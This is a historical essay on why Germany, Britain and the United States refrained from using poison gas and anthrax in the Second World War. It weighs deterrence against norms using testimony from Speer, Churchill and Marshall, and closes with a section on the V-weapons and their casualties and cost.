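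Both men also had much to gain from this story. Ambros had helped build IG Farben's factory at Auschwitz, and the tribunal later sentenced him to eight years for his part in using slave labour. In his defence he described himself as an outsider to the official economic organisation, whom officials approached simply as a chemist. That is hard to reconcile with his leadership of the gas committee. Speer, who had used forced labour on an enormous scale, was on trial for his life. He told the court that he had planned to kill Hitler, Goebbels and Bormann with poison gas in February 1945, but had given up when he found that the bunker's air supply had new protection.

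Speer told Jackson that he was not expert enough to describe the gas weapons in detail and that he knew of the plans to use them only at second hand. Yet if Ambros is right, Speer had reported to Hitler on the subject in person in May 1943 and had dealt with the new proposal himself in August 1944. The wording of Speer's testimony is also uncertain in places. Jackson asked whether the Germans had experimented with the gases, and Speer's reply begins "That I can tell you" in one English version and "That, I can't tell you" in Harvard Law School Library's typescript from the International Military Tribunal, *Transcript for IMT* (1946).

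Some of what they said is still usable. Speer cited Allied findings to support his claim that production stopped, and said that his October letter to Hitler still existed. His motive is much less certain, because the excuse he gave Hitler, that other industries needed the ingredients more, may have been the real reason. Hitler's order to keep the factories going is also credible, and it fits Ambros's description of him as wanting a stockpile but not necessarily wanting to use it.

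The claim that no soldier favoured gas is weaker. Officers pleaded with Hitler to use sarin, according to *Hitler gassed Jews during WWII but refused to use sarin against military* (Bangor Daily News, 2017). The same story appears in *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, which mistakenly says Germany's 12,000 tons of nerve agent was sarin, when nearly all of it was tabun. Ambros did say that the army wanted more tabun, but the army may have wanted it to deter an enemy rather than to attack one.

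### Too little gas and too little protection

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro gives weight to reasons unrelated to the enemy's response. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), he notes that when the war began, Germany did not have many of its newest agents in a form it could deliver. Early victories with conventional weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials then led it to give gas a lower priority. He thinks this would have happened even without the fear of retaliation, which he says significantly influenced "at least the armed forces".

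Short supplies explain Germany's restraint well in the first years of the war but poorly in the last. According to Schmaltz, the nerve agents were ready for use in the summer of 1942, and by the end of the war most of the stock was ready to fire. In 1943 Germany had met less than half of the General Staff's requirements, but these were based on what planners thought a gas war would consume, and a single surprise attack needs far less. Germany eventually had eighty times as much tabun by weight as the chlorine it had released at Ypres, and tabun is far more poisonous. Schmaltz expects that the Allies would have suffered heavy losses, because gas masks alone do not give enough protection against nerve agents. An American army textbook quoted by Hot Air suggests that German nerve gas attacks "might have altered the outcome of that conflict".

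Germany's own lack of protection was a more lasting problem. By 1939 the government had issued enough masks for only about a third of the population. Schmaltz says that civilians never had enough and that even the armed forces did not have masks for everyone. Poor protection matters mainly because it raises the damage that a gas attack in reply would do, so it is part of the fear of retaliation.

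German divisions relied on horses to haul guns and supplies, especially as fuel ran short. *The Military Conflict*, a University of Texas at Austin course website, reports that when questioners at Nuremberg asked Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, why Germany had not used gas, he cited the horses and said that no gas mask would fit them. Armies had put masks on horses in the First World War, though an animal pulling a heavy load through contaminated country would have struggled in one. An army that lost its horses to gas could neither supply itself nor retreat, so the danger was real for the Germans and much less serious for the British and Americans, who moved by truck. But Göring was explaining himself to his captors, and it is hard to believe that horses alone explain Germany's restraint.

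### A fast war had little use for gas

From 1939 to 1941 Germany won by moving quickly. Schmaltz points out that gas would have been little use in the motorised attacks on Poland and the countries to the west, because German troops would have had to advance over the ground they had just contaminated.

Germany had an excuse to use gas in the first days of the war but did not take it. On 8 September 1939, retreating Polish troops blew up a bridge at Jasło with mustard gas mines, apparently mistaking them for ordinary explosives. The gas injured fourteen German soldiers, two of whom died. The army sent experts to investigate, and the incident led directly to the experiments at Sachsenhausen, but German commanders, who were already winning the campaign, did not retaliate with gas.

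In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro argues that the customs and beliefs of military organisations did more than the balance of power or international norms to decide what each country wanted to hold back in the Second World War. An army that thinks in terms of speed and breakthrough sees gas as a nuisance and does not train for it or ask for it. Frederic Brown, an American army officer, had made a related argument in *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints* (1968), that soldiers in all the major armies had never accepted gas as a normal part of fighting.

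German military opinion was more divided than this suggests, and some Germans saw gas as a route to victory. Thompson (2021), in *The Pale Death*, traces doubts about gas back to Ypres, where the uncertain conduct and outcome of the first attack made many officers question whether anyone could control it. But he also describes Nazi leaders of civil air defence who welcomed the prospect of a gas war because they believed that Germans were technically superior and would survive it better than other peoples. His notes list a 1938 German government file on using the chemical industry to fight a war-winning campaign. The historian Rolf-Dieter Müller titled his study of these preparations *World Power Status through the Use of Poison Gas?*

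The argument from speed also stopped applying halfway through the war. After the defeats of 1943 Germany was mostly defending, and contaminated ground hinders an attacker more than a defender. A calculating general should have found gas more attractive in 1944, when the Allied troops landing by sea in Normandy had to come ashore on a few beaches, than in 1940. The renewed pressure that Ambros and Speer describe dates from this period, though they said it came from politicians.

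### Bombers over German cities

By 1944 fear of retaliation had become the most convincing reason for restraint. The timing supports this explanation, since Schmaltz says that when the nerve agents were ready in the summer of 1942, the Allies already had air superiority and the Western powers were threatening to retaliate. Summer 1942 is early to speak of Allied air superiority over Germany, but a thousand British bombers had attacked Cologne at the end of May, and Winston Churchill had publicly promised that month to use gas against Germany if Hitler used it against the Soviet Union.

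German civilians would also have suffered most if both sides had started using gas. Germany could still have fired gas shells at soldiers in 1944, but The National Interest describes its bomber force by that summer as a skeleton. British and American bombers could reach almost any German city, and most people there had no adequate mask.

David Moore, a toxicologist whom Hot Air quotes, thinks Hitler expected retaliation, "if not in kind". Conventional retaliation seems less likely to have worried him by 1944, because Allied bombers were already burning German cities and the threat of more bombing would have added little to the losses he expected. The main added risk of using tabun was that the Allies would respond with gas.

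The evidence is much better for the generals than for Hitler. Speer reports their fear, Legro finds it significant on other evidence, and the fear was sensible. For Hitler, historians have little more than Ambros's memory that Hitler kept asking about the other side. Moon's *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (1984) discusses the wartime experience in terms of deterrence. Many accounts are more guarded. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's teaching text *The history of chemical warfare* lists a balance of terror and civil defence preparations among several factors that helped to prevent gas warfare in Europe.

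### Hitler's own gassing

According to the University of Texas at Austin, a British gas attack near Ypres temporarily blinded Hitler on 14 October 1918, and he spent weeks in hospital. Some historians have traced his later reluctance to use gas to this experience.

The theory that Hitler avoided using gas because he had been gassed in the First World War has little support beyond his biography. At the 1943 conference he was disappointed to have so little gas, and in 1944 he refused to let Speer stop making it. His regime also murdered millions of people in gas chambers. These facts don't quite disprove the theory, because he could have dreaded gas on the battlefield while wanting a large stock to frighten his enemies and not caring what it did to people he wanted dead. But a theory that fits almost any behaviour explains little. The University of Texas page also mentions a worry about lasting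 damage to the land, as in parts of France after 1918. This is hard to believe of Hitler, who by March 1945 was trying to wreck his own country.

### Spring 1945

In the last months of the war Hitler no longer had much reason to fear retaliation. In court, Speer read out a letter he had sent Hitler on 29 March 1945, recording what Hitler had told him on 18 March. Hitler had said that if the war was lost, the nation would perish too, and there was no need to consider what the German people would need to survive. Those who remained would be "only the inferior ones". The letter was Speer's own account, but the court also had Hitler's order of 19 March to destroy the country's industry, transport and supplies. When the question arose on 23 April of whether Göring should negotiate the surrender, Hitler told Speer that it did not matter who did it.

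In the simple model, a leader like this has almost nothing left to lose, so even certain retaliation should not deter him. Political scientists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for reckless risks that leaders take because defeat is otherwise certain, and Hitler had taken one with conventional forces in the Ardennes in December 1944. If only fear for German cities had kept him from using gas, he should have used it at this point.

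He may have held back partly because he no longer had the means to use nerve gas well. Schmaltz says that Allied bombing of fuel plants from July 1944 left the air force without enough petrol to fly. The Red Army overran Dyhernfurth early in 1945. But artillery could still fire gas shells, and Germany went on launching V-2 rockets with ordinary explosive until late March. In these final months the armed forces used transport to move their nerve gas munitions away from the advancing Allies, even though Speer reckoned that the country had only 20 to 50 per cent of its normal traffic capacity. They seem to have cared more about keeping the gas out of enemy hands than about firing it.

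Germany also had less to gain by April 1945. The fighting was on German soil, and gas used in Berlin would have killed Berliners, and possibly the people in Hitler's bunker. At most it could have delayed the end by a few weeks, or served as revenge. If the gain was that small, we can learn little from non-use in 1945 about whether deterrence still worked. The earlier opportunity, in the summer of 1944, would then be the better test, and the threat of retaliation was still intact at that point.

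The people around Hitler had more to lose than he did. In February 1945, after the bombing of Dresden, Goebbels urged him to withdraw from the Geneva Convention. The Convention protected prisoners of war and was separate from the Geneva Protocol, which banned gas, but the purpose of leaving it was to fight on without regard to any international agreement. In testimony preserved by Harvard Law School Library, Speer said Goebbels's deputy had told him that Hitler approved of the idea but the military leaders blocked it.

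Other evidence partly supports him. In its judgment on Alfred Jodl, the armed forces' chief of operations, which PHDN also reproduces, the Nuremberg court found that he had argued against leaving the convention because the disadvantages outweighed the advantages. An archivist's note to Harvard Law School Library's *Extracts from Fuehrer conference* records that Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, recommended that Germany take whatever measures it considered necessary without formally renouncing the convention. Neither argument had much to do with conscience, and Dönitz wanted to break the rules without facing the consequences.

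These men expected to live in a defeated Germany, and some must have expected to stand trial there. They still had reason to fear both retaliation and later punishment, and Speer gave the prospect of punishment as the reason for his own conduct. He also claimed that after January 1945 officials could carry out almost any sensible measure against Hitler's policy, because so many others were quietly willing to help. He had an interest in saying so, but many of Hitler's demolition orders did go unfulfilled.

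The best argument for taking Hitler's own experience of being gassed in 1918 seriously is that, of the proposed causes, only this one would have weighed on him as much in April 1945 as in 1939. It is also possible that he never came close to ordering the use of gas, or that he ordered it and was ignored. No such order has come to light, but officials were burning files and passing on orders by word of mouth, so the lack of a record does not prove that he never gave one.

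## Why did Britain and the United States not use gas or anthrax?

German officials destroyed many of their papers on gas, but the British and American governments kept most of theirs, so historians can follow the arguments among their ministers and generals. These were mostly about what gas would achieve and how the enemy would reply. Both governments condemned gas in public but considered using it first. M. Girard Dorsey's history of British, American and Canadian policy, *Holding Their Breath* (2023), found that the experts who worked on gas did not see it as obsolete or taboo.

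### The invasion beaches

After France fell in June 1940, Britain expected a German landing, and its army had left most of its heavy equipment at Dunkirk. General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas on German troops as they came ashore, even if Germany had not used it first. In a passage quoted by the International Churchill Society (2022), he argued that Britain should adopt "whatever means appear to offer the best chance of success" against an enemy who recognised no rules.

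Winston Churchill, who had become prime minister in May, agreed. He seems to have worried less about the Geneva Protocol, which bound Britain in a war with Germany, than about how little gas the country had. When production fell behind, he asked who was responsible and wrote that those concerned "should be beaten up".

The simple model of a leader's choice explains well enough why Britain would consider using gas against a German landing. Gas might have stopped the landing and saved the country, and German retaliation with gas on London was not obviously worse than occupation. Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether Churchill would have given the order.

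Churchill set a stricter rule for attacks on German cities. On 28 September 1940 he told his military chiefs to study retaliation against German civilians on the largest possible scale, but said, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply." The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) records that the chiefs then asked the Air Ministry to prepare for "instant retaliation". Richard Overy writes in EuropeNow's review of *Holding Their Breath* (2024) that by 1943–44 the Royal Air Force had enlarged its stock of gas bombs and listed German cities to smother with gas at the first sign that Germany was using it.

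### Warnings on behalf of allies

In May 1942, after hearing that Germany might use gas on the Eastern Front, Churchill announced that Britain would treat gas used without provocation against the Soviet Union "exactly as if it were used against ourselves" (as reported in Time). He warned that German cities would suffer for it. In April 1943 he telegraphed Stalin about a rumour from Spain that Germany planned to use gas on the Soviet front. According to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1943), he offered to renew the warning, and he soon did.

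Threats on behalf of another country are usually hard to believe, but Churchill's was more believable than most because British bombers were already burning German cities. There is little evidence, however, that it changed a German decision. Churchill had only rumours of a German plan, and no reliable record shows that Hitler was about to use gas in Russia and then decided against it.

American officials disagreed about whether to state a policy on gas publicly. The historian Barton Bernstein recounts in *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) that soon after Pearl Harbor, Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted to promise publicly that the United States would observe the ban on gas. Secretary of War Henry Stimson objected that a promise would make the country look weak and start a debate that would delay production. He thought that "the only deterrent is fear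 of our retaliation", and that saying nothing would best preserve that fear.

On 5 June 1942, after China had reported Japanese gas attacks, President Franklin Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure" if the attacks continued (Roosevelt 1942, *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas*). Reports of gas in China kept arriving, but he did not act. Bernstein says Roosevelt and his advisers correctly believed that local commanders had decided on the attacks and that Japan had not adopted a new policy. Dorsey, as summarised by Overy, thinks the Allies needed solid proof that gas was an approved enemy tactic before retaliating, and they did not have it. Roosevelt's inaction gave Japan some reason to think the threat did not cover small attacks on Chinese troops.

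Roosevelt could not have quickly carried out his threat to retaliate with gas. Kleber and Birdsell (1966), in *The Chemical Warfare Service*, a volume of the US Army's official history, concluded that swift retaliation would have been impossible in June 1942 because the army had so little gas overseas. Even after the autumn of 1943, American air forces had only enough gas bombs for fourteen days in Europe and five days in the south-west Pacific. The Germans apparently overestimated these stocks. If so, they were deterred partly by weapons that the Americans did not yet have in place.

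### Roosevelt's pledge and the disaster at Bari

In April 1943 the British told Washington about Churchill's renewed warning. Dunn's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1943) records that Roosevelt saw no useful purpose in adding to it. Six weeks later he had changed his mind, and on 8 June 1943 he declared that the United States would "under no circumstances resort to the use of such weapons" unless its enemies used them first, in which case it would retaliate fully and swiftly. *Gas Warfare* (Papers Past), a New Zealand press report of the time, shows that the threat covered an attack on any of the United Nations, as the wartime alliance called itself. Berlin radio replied that the "Anglo-Saxons" were preparing an alibi for using forbidden weapons (Evening Post, *German Repudiation*, 1943).

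The alliance did not extend this protection to the people Germany was gassing. The Museum of Tolerance's *Pressing at the Limits* examines how the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation asked Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped murdering Jews. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, replied that the matter was outside their responsibility. They reserved the threat for protecting soldiers and allied states.

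Unlike Churchill, Roosevelt had a settled moral objection to gas. In 1937 he vetoed a bill to rename the army's Chemical Warfare Service the Chemical Corps, calling the use of chemicals in war inhuman. His 1943 pledge affected military planning. Bernstein argues that officers who knew the president's view did not seriously plan for first use, so he seldom faced a detailed proposal that might have tested his commitment.

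The Allies had to keep gas near the front to retaliate quickly, which put their own troops and nearby civilians at risk. On 2 December 1943 German aircraft bombed the port of Bari in southern Italy and hit the *John Harvey*, an American cargo ship with a secret load of mustard gas bombs. Mustard spread through the oily water and the smoke. The doctors ashore did not know what they were treating, and more than 80 of some 600 military patients died. Nobody reliably counted the Italian civilian casualties.

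Dorsey describes at length how hard the Allies worked to hide the cause of the casualties at Bari. Besides embarrassment, they feared that if Germany learned the Americans were bringing gas into Italy, it might assume they meant to use it and strike first. Schelling analysed this as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. But secrecy also weakened deterrence, because a stock that the enemy doesn't know about cannot deter him. The Allies needed both Roosevelt's public warnings and the concealment at Bari, although the two worked against each other.

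### Churchill's minute of July 1944

In mid-June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. By early July they had killed about 2,700 people, injured 10,000 and damaged more than 200,000 homes. On 6 July Churchill sent his military advisers a memo asking for "a cold-blooded calculation" of how Britain would benefit from using poison gas. He was considering drenching the cities of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and many other cities, so that most of their inhabitants would need constant medical attention. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* gives the number of cities in the plans as 100.

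Churchill dismissed the moral objection. He wrote that everybody had used gas in the First World War without complaint from the Church, while the bombing of open cities had been regarded as forbidden, and now everybody bombed cities. It was "simply a question of fashion changing", like the length of women's skirts. However, he would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death, or if it would shorten the war by a year.

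Churchill also argued from deterrence, in a passage the British MP Julian Lewis quotes in *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013). He said Germany had refrained from using gas only because it feared retaliation, and "What is to their detriment is to our advantage." Germany's fear showed that it expected a gas war to leave it worse off, but such a war could have left Britain worse off too. The planners made the relevant comparison, between a gas war and the war Britain was already winning.

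Their report of 26 July advised against gas on military grounds alone. Bombers carrying gas would be diverted from attacks on German industry and cities, which the planners thought more effective. They did not expect gas to be decisive, and they thought it would slow the Allied advance in France. They also thought Germany would probably retaliate against England with devastating effect, and perhaps elsewhere in Europe and against Allied prisoners. In the model's terms, the planners put G, the extra gain over ordinary explosives, close to zero. When G is that low, even a small chance of retaliation is enough to rule out using gas.

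Churchill gave way on 29 July, writing that he was "not at all convinced by this negative report". He complained that he could not make headway against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time", which suggests that he also faced some moral opposition, although the planners had left morality out. The intelligence officer Reginald Jones, in Papers Past's *Churchill considered using poison gas*, remembered him also raising the subject in person at a War Cabinet committee that year. His advisers used calculations to persuade him to hold back, and his own conscience did not restrain him at any stage.

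The staff's advice against gas in July 1944 is good evidence of rational restraint, but it is not very reassuring, because the advice depended on the state of the war that month. If the bombers had been failing, or the flying bombs had been killing ten times as many people, the same staff using the same method might have recommended gas.

### Was the anthrax ready?

The planners also considered anthrax, code-named "N", and were more impressed by it than by gas. According to Bernstein, the Joint Planning Staff called it the only Allied biological weapon that could probably make a material difference before the end of 1945. The staff also thought that large-scale use might have a major effect on the course of the war, though they lacked final scientific proof.

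Britain began its germ programme so that it could retaliate if Germany used germ weapons. By 1943 it had one crude weapon, several million cattle cakes containing anthrax, meant to kill German livestock. It had no useful stock of anthrax bombs. Churchill approved an order for half a million of them from the United States in March 1944, but the planners reported that supplies would still be inadequate well into 1945. The American factory built to make them had not got beyond trial runs when the war ended.

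We therefore learn little about restraint from Britain's decision not to use anthrax bombs. Bernstein thinks an ample supply might have tempted Churchill. In *Poison Gas*, a later exchange with a reader, he accepted that practical doubts about controlling such weapons may have influenced the advisers who rejected both gas and anthrax. Germany had no germ weapons ready, but the Allies did not know that.

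### Tarawa to Okinawa

In November 1943 American marines took the Pacific island of Tarawa in four days and suffered more than 3,400 casualties. The Japanese defenders had fought from bunkers that shells and bombs could not clear. The next month Major General William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, pleaded with his superiors to start using gas. He argued that Japan could not retaliate with gas because the Americans controlled the air.

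Porter's organisation had large resources but little to do. In the mid-1930s it had about 500 army personnel and an average annual budget of $1.5 million. In 1942 it received a billion dollars and had more than 60,000 people. Some newspapers took Porter's side, and the *New York Daily News* published an editorial titled "We Should Have Used Gas At Tarawa", but about three-quarters of Americans disagreed. Time's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* argued that the public was right to oppose gas, but did so for the wrong reasons because lurid writing had fed its imagination.

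The army turned Porter down because, as Major General Thomas Handy of its Operations Division explained, using gas in the Pacific might give Germany an excuse to use it when the Allies were about to land in France. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American landing force, thought that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach would have been decisive, and an army expert estimated after the war that German gas could have delayed the invasion by six months. British commanders even questioned General Eisenhower's use of white phosphorus, an incendiary that also makes smoke, because they feared Germany might treat it as a chemical weapon, but he refused to give it up.

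The navy and air force had their own objections. Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, thought no chemical was as effective as high explosive "hit for hit and pound for pound". The air force turned down a proposal to spray mustard gas on Japanese rice fields because bombing other targets would bring quicker results.

After further heavy losses on Iwo Jima in February and March 1945, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas before the landing on Okinawa. He thought a week in gas masks would leave the defenders too weak to resist. Marshall later said that the main obstacle was British fear that Germany, in its last weeks, would use gas in Europe.

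Moon's *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* presents American policy as shaped by the alliance, and its subtitle raises the possibility that the policy was a captive of the coalition. Porter and Marshall both illustrate this point. The United States had little to fear from Japanese gas, but it held back to protect British cities and the soldiers of several countries in Europe. In the model, a government's loss from retaliation includes its allies' losses for as long as it needs those allies.

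### If the war had gone on

On 29 May 1945, three weeks after Germany surrendered, Marshall met Stimson and John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war. He proposed using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance to "drench them and sicken them" until they had no will left to fight. The gas did not have to be the newest kind and could possibly be mustard. He saw it as no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. At the same meeting he was reluctant to drop the atomic bomb on civilians and suggested a naval base as its first target.

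Kleber and Birdsell wrote in 1966 that gas had no advocates in high places apart from "minor stirrings" near the end of the war. The record of this meeting, declassified later, shows that the head of the army was an advocate. Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use gas at once on Japan itself. McCloy wanted to reconsider the policy before mounting casualties led the public to demand it.

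In Project Sphinx, the army also tested ways of attacking caves and bunkers like those the Japanese were defending, including with gas. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* quotes Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the Chemical Warfare Service calling gas "the most promising of all weapons" against cave defences. *Chemical and Biological Warfare as Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes an initial plan, based on a June 1945 Chemical Warfare Service study, to drop thousands of phosgene bombs on Tokyo.

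By then Japan had almost no means of retaliation. It had made about 7,500 tons of chemical agents during the war, compared with some 135,000 tons made in the United States, and it had lost control of the air. Kleber and Birdsell thought a suicide gas attack on the American fleet had been possible off Okinawa, but American army planners expected retaliation only "to a limited extent", mainly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea.

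In the model's base example, a leader gains 25 from using the weapon if nobody retaliates. If the chance of retaliation falls to 0.05 and the loss from retaliation stays at 100, the expected loss is only 5, so using gas has a positive expected payoff. The only other restraint in the model is N, the harm a leader suffers even without retaliation. For the United States in the summer of 1945, N came mostly from Roosevelt's pledge, foreign and domestic opinion, and the consent of allies such as China, whose people would have been exposed to Japanese revenge.

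Moral and political objections still carried some weight. On 20 June Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, reminded Marshall that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out first use. A year earlier Leahy had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would "violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". Army officials considered whether the government could pretend that Japan had used gas first, but doubted that it could keep the lie secret for long. There is no sign that Marshall ever put the proposal to Harry Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died in April.

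But opposition was weakening. Support for using gas had risen to nearly 40 percent in polls, and army planners thought that a "program of education" would persuade the rest of the public. Bernstein believes that Truman, who had not adopted Roosevelt's commitment, might have yielded if the fighting had gone on into the winter with thousands more American deaths. He also thinks that the atomic bombings would have made using gas easier, and Truman later wrote that the atomic bomb was far worse than gas.

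It was not certain that the United States would use gas. Marshall called it useful but never said it was necessary, and the navy and the air force hoped to defeat Japan without an invasion. The army would also have had to ship far more gas across the Pacific, where the central command had only enough for an area about the size of Iwo Jima. But the invasion was due to begin in November, and if the landings had gone as badly as Okinawa, it seems more likely than not that the United States would have used gas.

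### Was it fear or a norm?

The political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain this record. One of their main examples is the Pacific, where gas would have been very effective against troops in caves and tunnels and where, they say, there was no threat of retaliation. Richard Price developed the argument on gas further in his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*.

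For most of the war, American commanders feared that using gas in the Pacific would bring retaliation in Europe, as Handy's answer to Porter and the British objection over Okinawa show. The Pacific tested the norm against gas without that fear for just over three months, between the German and Japanese surrenders. In that time the head of the army argued for using gas, and the invasion that would have forced a decision had not begun.

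Price and Tannenwald ask a harder question for deterrence theory: why did governments fear retaliation with gas more than any other kind? Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities although each knew that the other would retaliate. Overy calls this a paradox and notes that the origins of the special dread of gas are not entirely clear. Price traces this dread partly to accident. After 1918, chemical manufacturers and gas-warfare departments, especially in Britain and the United States, exaggerated the danger to win tariffs and save their budgets, which strengthened the campaign for a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, expert advisers unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state pushed through a complete prohibition.

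Someone who believes that leaders act on calculation can explain this restraint without appealing to dread. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule that two enemies can keep without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. Bombing had no such clear limit, because bombs aimed at a railway yard also fell on houses, and each side could see the other's misses as attacks on its civilians. On this view, the treaties mattered mainly because they set the limit on gas in advance. Even a leader with no moral objection to gas could see that the limit, once broken, would be hard to restore.

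Price and Tannenwald also argue that the norm worked indirectly, because politicians and the public abhorred gas, which left armies unprepared to use it. The American evidence partly supports them. Between the wars the army reduced its gas service to mainly defensive work, and every president from Warren Harding to Roosevelt condemned gas. Yet Kleber and Birdsell trace much of the neglect to commanders who had distrusted gas in 1918 because they feared retaliation and harm to their own men. In the 1920s Congress and industry saved the service, while the army's most senior generals opposed making it permanent.

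Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar compared wars between states statistically and concluded that the norm against chemical weapons explains the decline of chemical warfare better than deterrence does. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, a reply in the same journal, objected that the study presented data and rival explanations inaccurately.

Churchill and Roosevelt are a better comparison, because they faced the same enemy and had the same weapon. Churchill had no moral objection to gas. He asked for a calculation of whether it would help, and grudgingly accepted the answer that it would not. Roosevelt did object, and for most of the war his officers did not press him for such a calculation. Marshall wanted to use gas on Okinawa while Roosevelt was still alive, but there is no record that he asked Roosevelt for it.

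## Why did Germany fire the V-weapons at cities?

German flying bombs were landing on London in July 1944 while Churchill's planners were deciding whether to recommend gassing German cities. Between June 1944 and March 1945, Germany fired more than 20,000 missiles, most of them at London and Antwerp. The missiles carried ordinary explosive, killed thousands of people and had little effect on the war.

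The V-weapon campaign is hard to reconcile with the expectation that leaders will hold back weapons when they stand to lose more than they gain by using them. Germany spent scarce money, materials and skilled labour on the missiles, and it fired them at an enemy whose bombers could reach every German city. Hitler may have acted out of rage or self-deception, but he may also have had reasons that made sense to him in 1944.

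### A rocket first proposed for gas

*The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence reproduced on HyperWar, traces the German rocket to about 1930. The Treaty of Versailles had left the German army short of artillery, and the army's Ordnance Branch hoped rockets would make up for the shortage. Colonel Becker, head of the branch's ballistics section, recommended developing long-range rockets "in the first place as gas weapons". The idea of bombarding distant targets with explosive came later.

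Captain Walter Dornberger, who ran the rocket work from the early 1930s, had served in the First World War with the Paris Gun, a railway gun that shelled Paris from more than 70 miles away. The Germans had hoped to break French morale with it, but its shells held only 22 pounds of explosive and little more than 300 of them fell on the city. According to Kloeppel's *The Military Utility of German Rocketry During World War II* (1997), Dornberger took the gun as his starting point. He wanted a rocket that could carry a hundred times the explosive twice as far, with half the rockets landing within about half a mile of the target. He believed that enough of them would force a city's population to submit.

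The German air force, the Luftwaffe, helped pay for the research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, where the army developed its rocket, later called the V-2. After the Luftwaffe's defeat in the Battle of Britain in 1940, the army's project rose in priority, and the Luftwaffe wanted its own long-range weapon. It developed a small pilotless aircraft with a simple jet engine, later called the V-1. Kloeppel blames the German high command for letting the two services compete without deciding what either weapon was for.

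Hitler was slow to take an interest in the V-2. He watched a rocket engine test in 1939 and was not convinced. In October 1942 a V-2 flew about 120 miles on course, but some five months later he dreamed that the rocket would never reach England and lost interest again. He also thought its one-ton warhead was too small and imagined one closer to ten tons. By the summer of 1943 Allied bombers were doing terrible damage to German cities, and he badly wanted an answer to them. Dornberger and his chief engineer, Wernher von Braun, showed him a film of the successful flight. By Dornberger's account, Hitler apologised for having doubted them and said that if Germany had had the rocket earlier, "it would have had decisive importance in the war". On 25 July, hours after the first of the great British raids on Hamburg, he ordered the largest possible output in the shortest possible time.

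A commission appointed to choose between the rocket and the flying bomb visited Peenemünde, where the army and the air force entertained its members, and recommended building both. Germany decided to do so in May 1943, two months before Hitler's order. In a test that July, a flying bomb travelled more than 150 miles and landed about half a mile from its aiming point, far more accurate than the weapon usually was in service.

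### What the missiles did

HyperWar's *The Flying-Bomb Offensive* and *The Long-Range Rocket Offensive*, both appendices to the official history, give the number of missiles Germany fired at Britain. A third appendix, HyperWar's *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*, gives the number of deaths. The figures for Antwerp come from *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* by Alexander, a serving British officer.

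| | V-1 flying bomb | V-2 rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Launched at Britain | 10,492 | 1,403 |
| Destroyed in flight by the defences | 3,957 | 0 |
| Landed in the London region | 2,419 | 517 |
| British civilians killed | 6,184 | 2,754 |
| Launched at Antwerp | 8,696 | 1,610 |

At Antwerp, V-1s and V-2s killed 3,440 Belgian civilians and 682 Allied servicemen. A single V-2 killed 567 of them when it hit a crowded cinema on 16 December 1944. Germany also fired at Brussels, Liège, Paris and other cities. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German V-Weapons* puts the total for all countries at more than 15,000 killed and 47,000 wounded.

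The V-1 was slow enough for guns and fast fighters to hit. In mid-July 1944 Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, moved almost a thousand anti-aircraft guns to the south coast, where new American radar sets and fuses worked best. According to Alexander, the guns had been destroying about one in ten of the flying bombs they engaged, and seven weeks after the move they were destroying nearly three in four. Nothing could stop a V-2, which arrived faster than sound and without warning. The worst V-2 hit in Britain killed 160 people in the New Cross Road in south-east London on 25 November.

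Ordinary bombing killed 51,509 British civilians during the war, nearly six times as many as the V-1 and V-2 missiles together.

Building the V-2 also killed people in Germany. After British bombers raided Peenemünde in August 1943, Hitler ordered production underground, and the SS sent concentration camp prisoners to enlarge the tunnels of an old mine near Nordhausen. *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor* (Neufeld, 2020) describes prisoners sleeping in the tunnels while the blasting went on day and night. About 3,000 died there by the end of the first winter, and the SS sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they had no chance of surviving.

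The SS sent some 60,000 people to this camp system, called Mittelbau-Dora, and between 20,000 and 25,000 of them died. Many of the dead had been digging factories for other weapons. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of the deaths to the V-2, about twice as many as the rocket killed when it landed. He thinks V-2 work outside Dora may have killed up to 10,000 more, though nobody has counted.

### How much did they cost?

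Dornberger put the price of a V-2 at 38,000 marks in a passage quoted by the blogger ckalitin (2026), but an amateur history site, *World War II German V-2 Program*, gives about 100,000. The higher figure fits the other evidence better, because a V-1 cost roughly 5,000 marks and a V-2 took twenty times as much productive effort, according to Hill's official despatch (The London Gazette, 1948).

Dornberger used his figure of 38,000 marks per rocket to argue that rockets were cheaper than bombers. He said that a bomber survived only five or six flights over England, dropping six to eight tons of bombs in total, and that losing it and its trained crew cost as much as thirty rockets. On those numbers, a bomber cost roughly 160,000 marks for each ton of bombs it dropped, while a rocket carried about a ton for 38,000.

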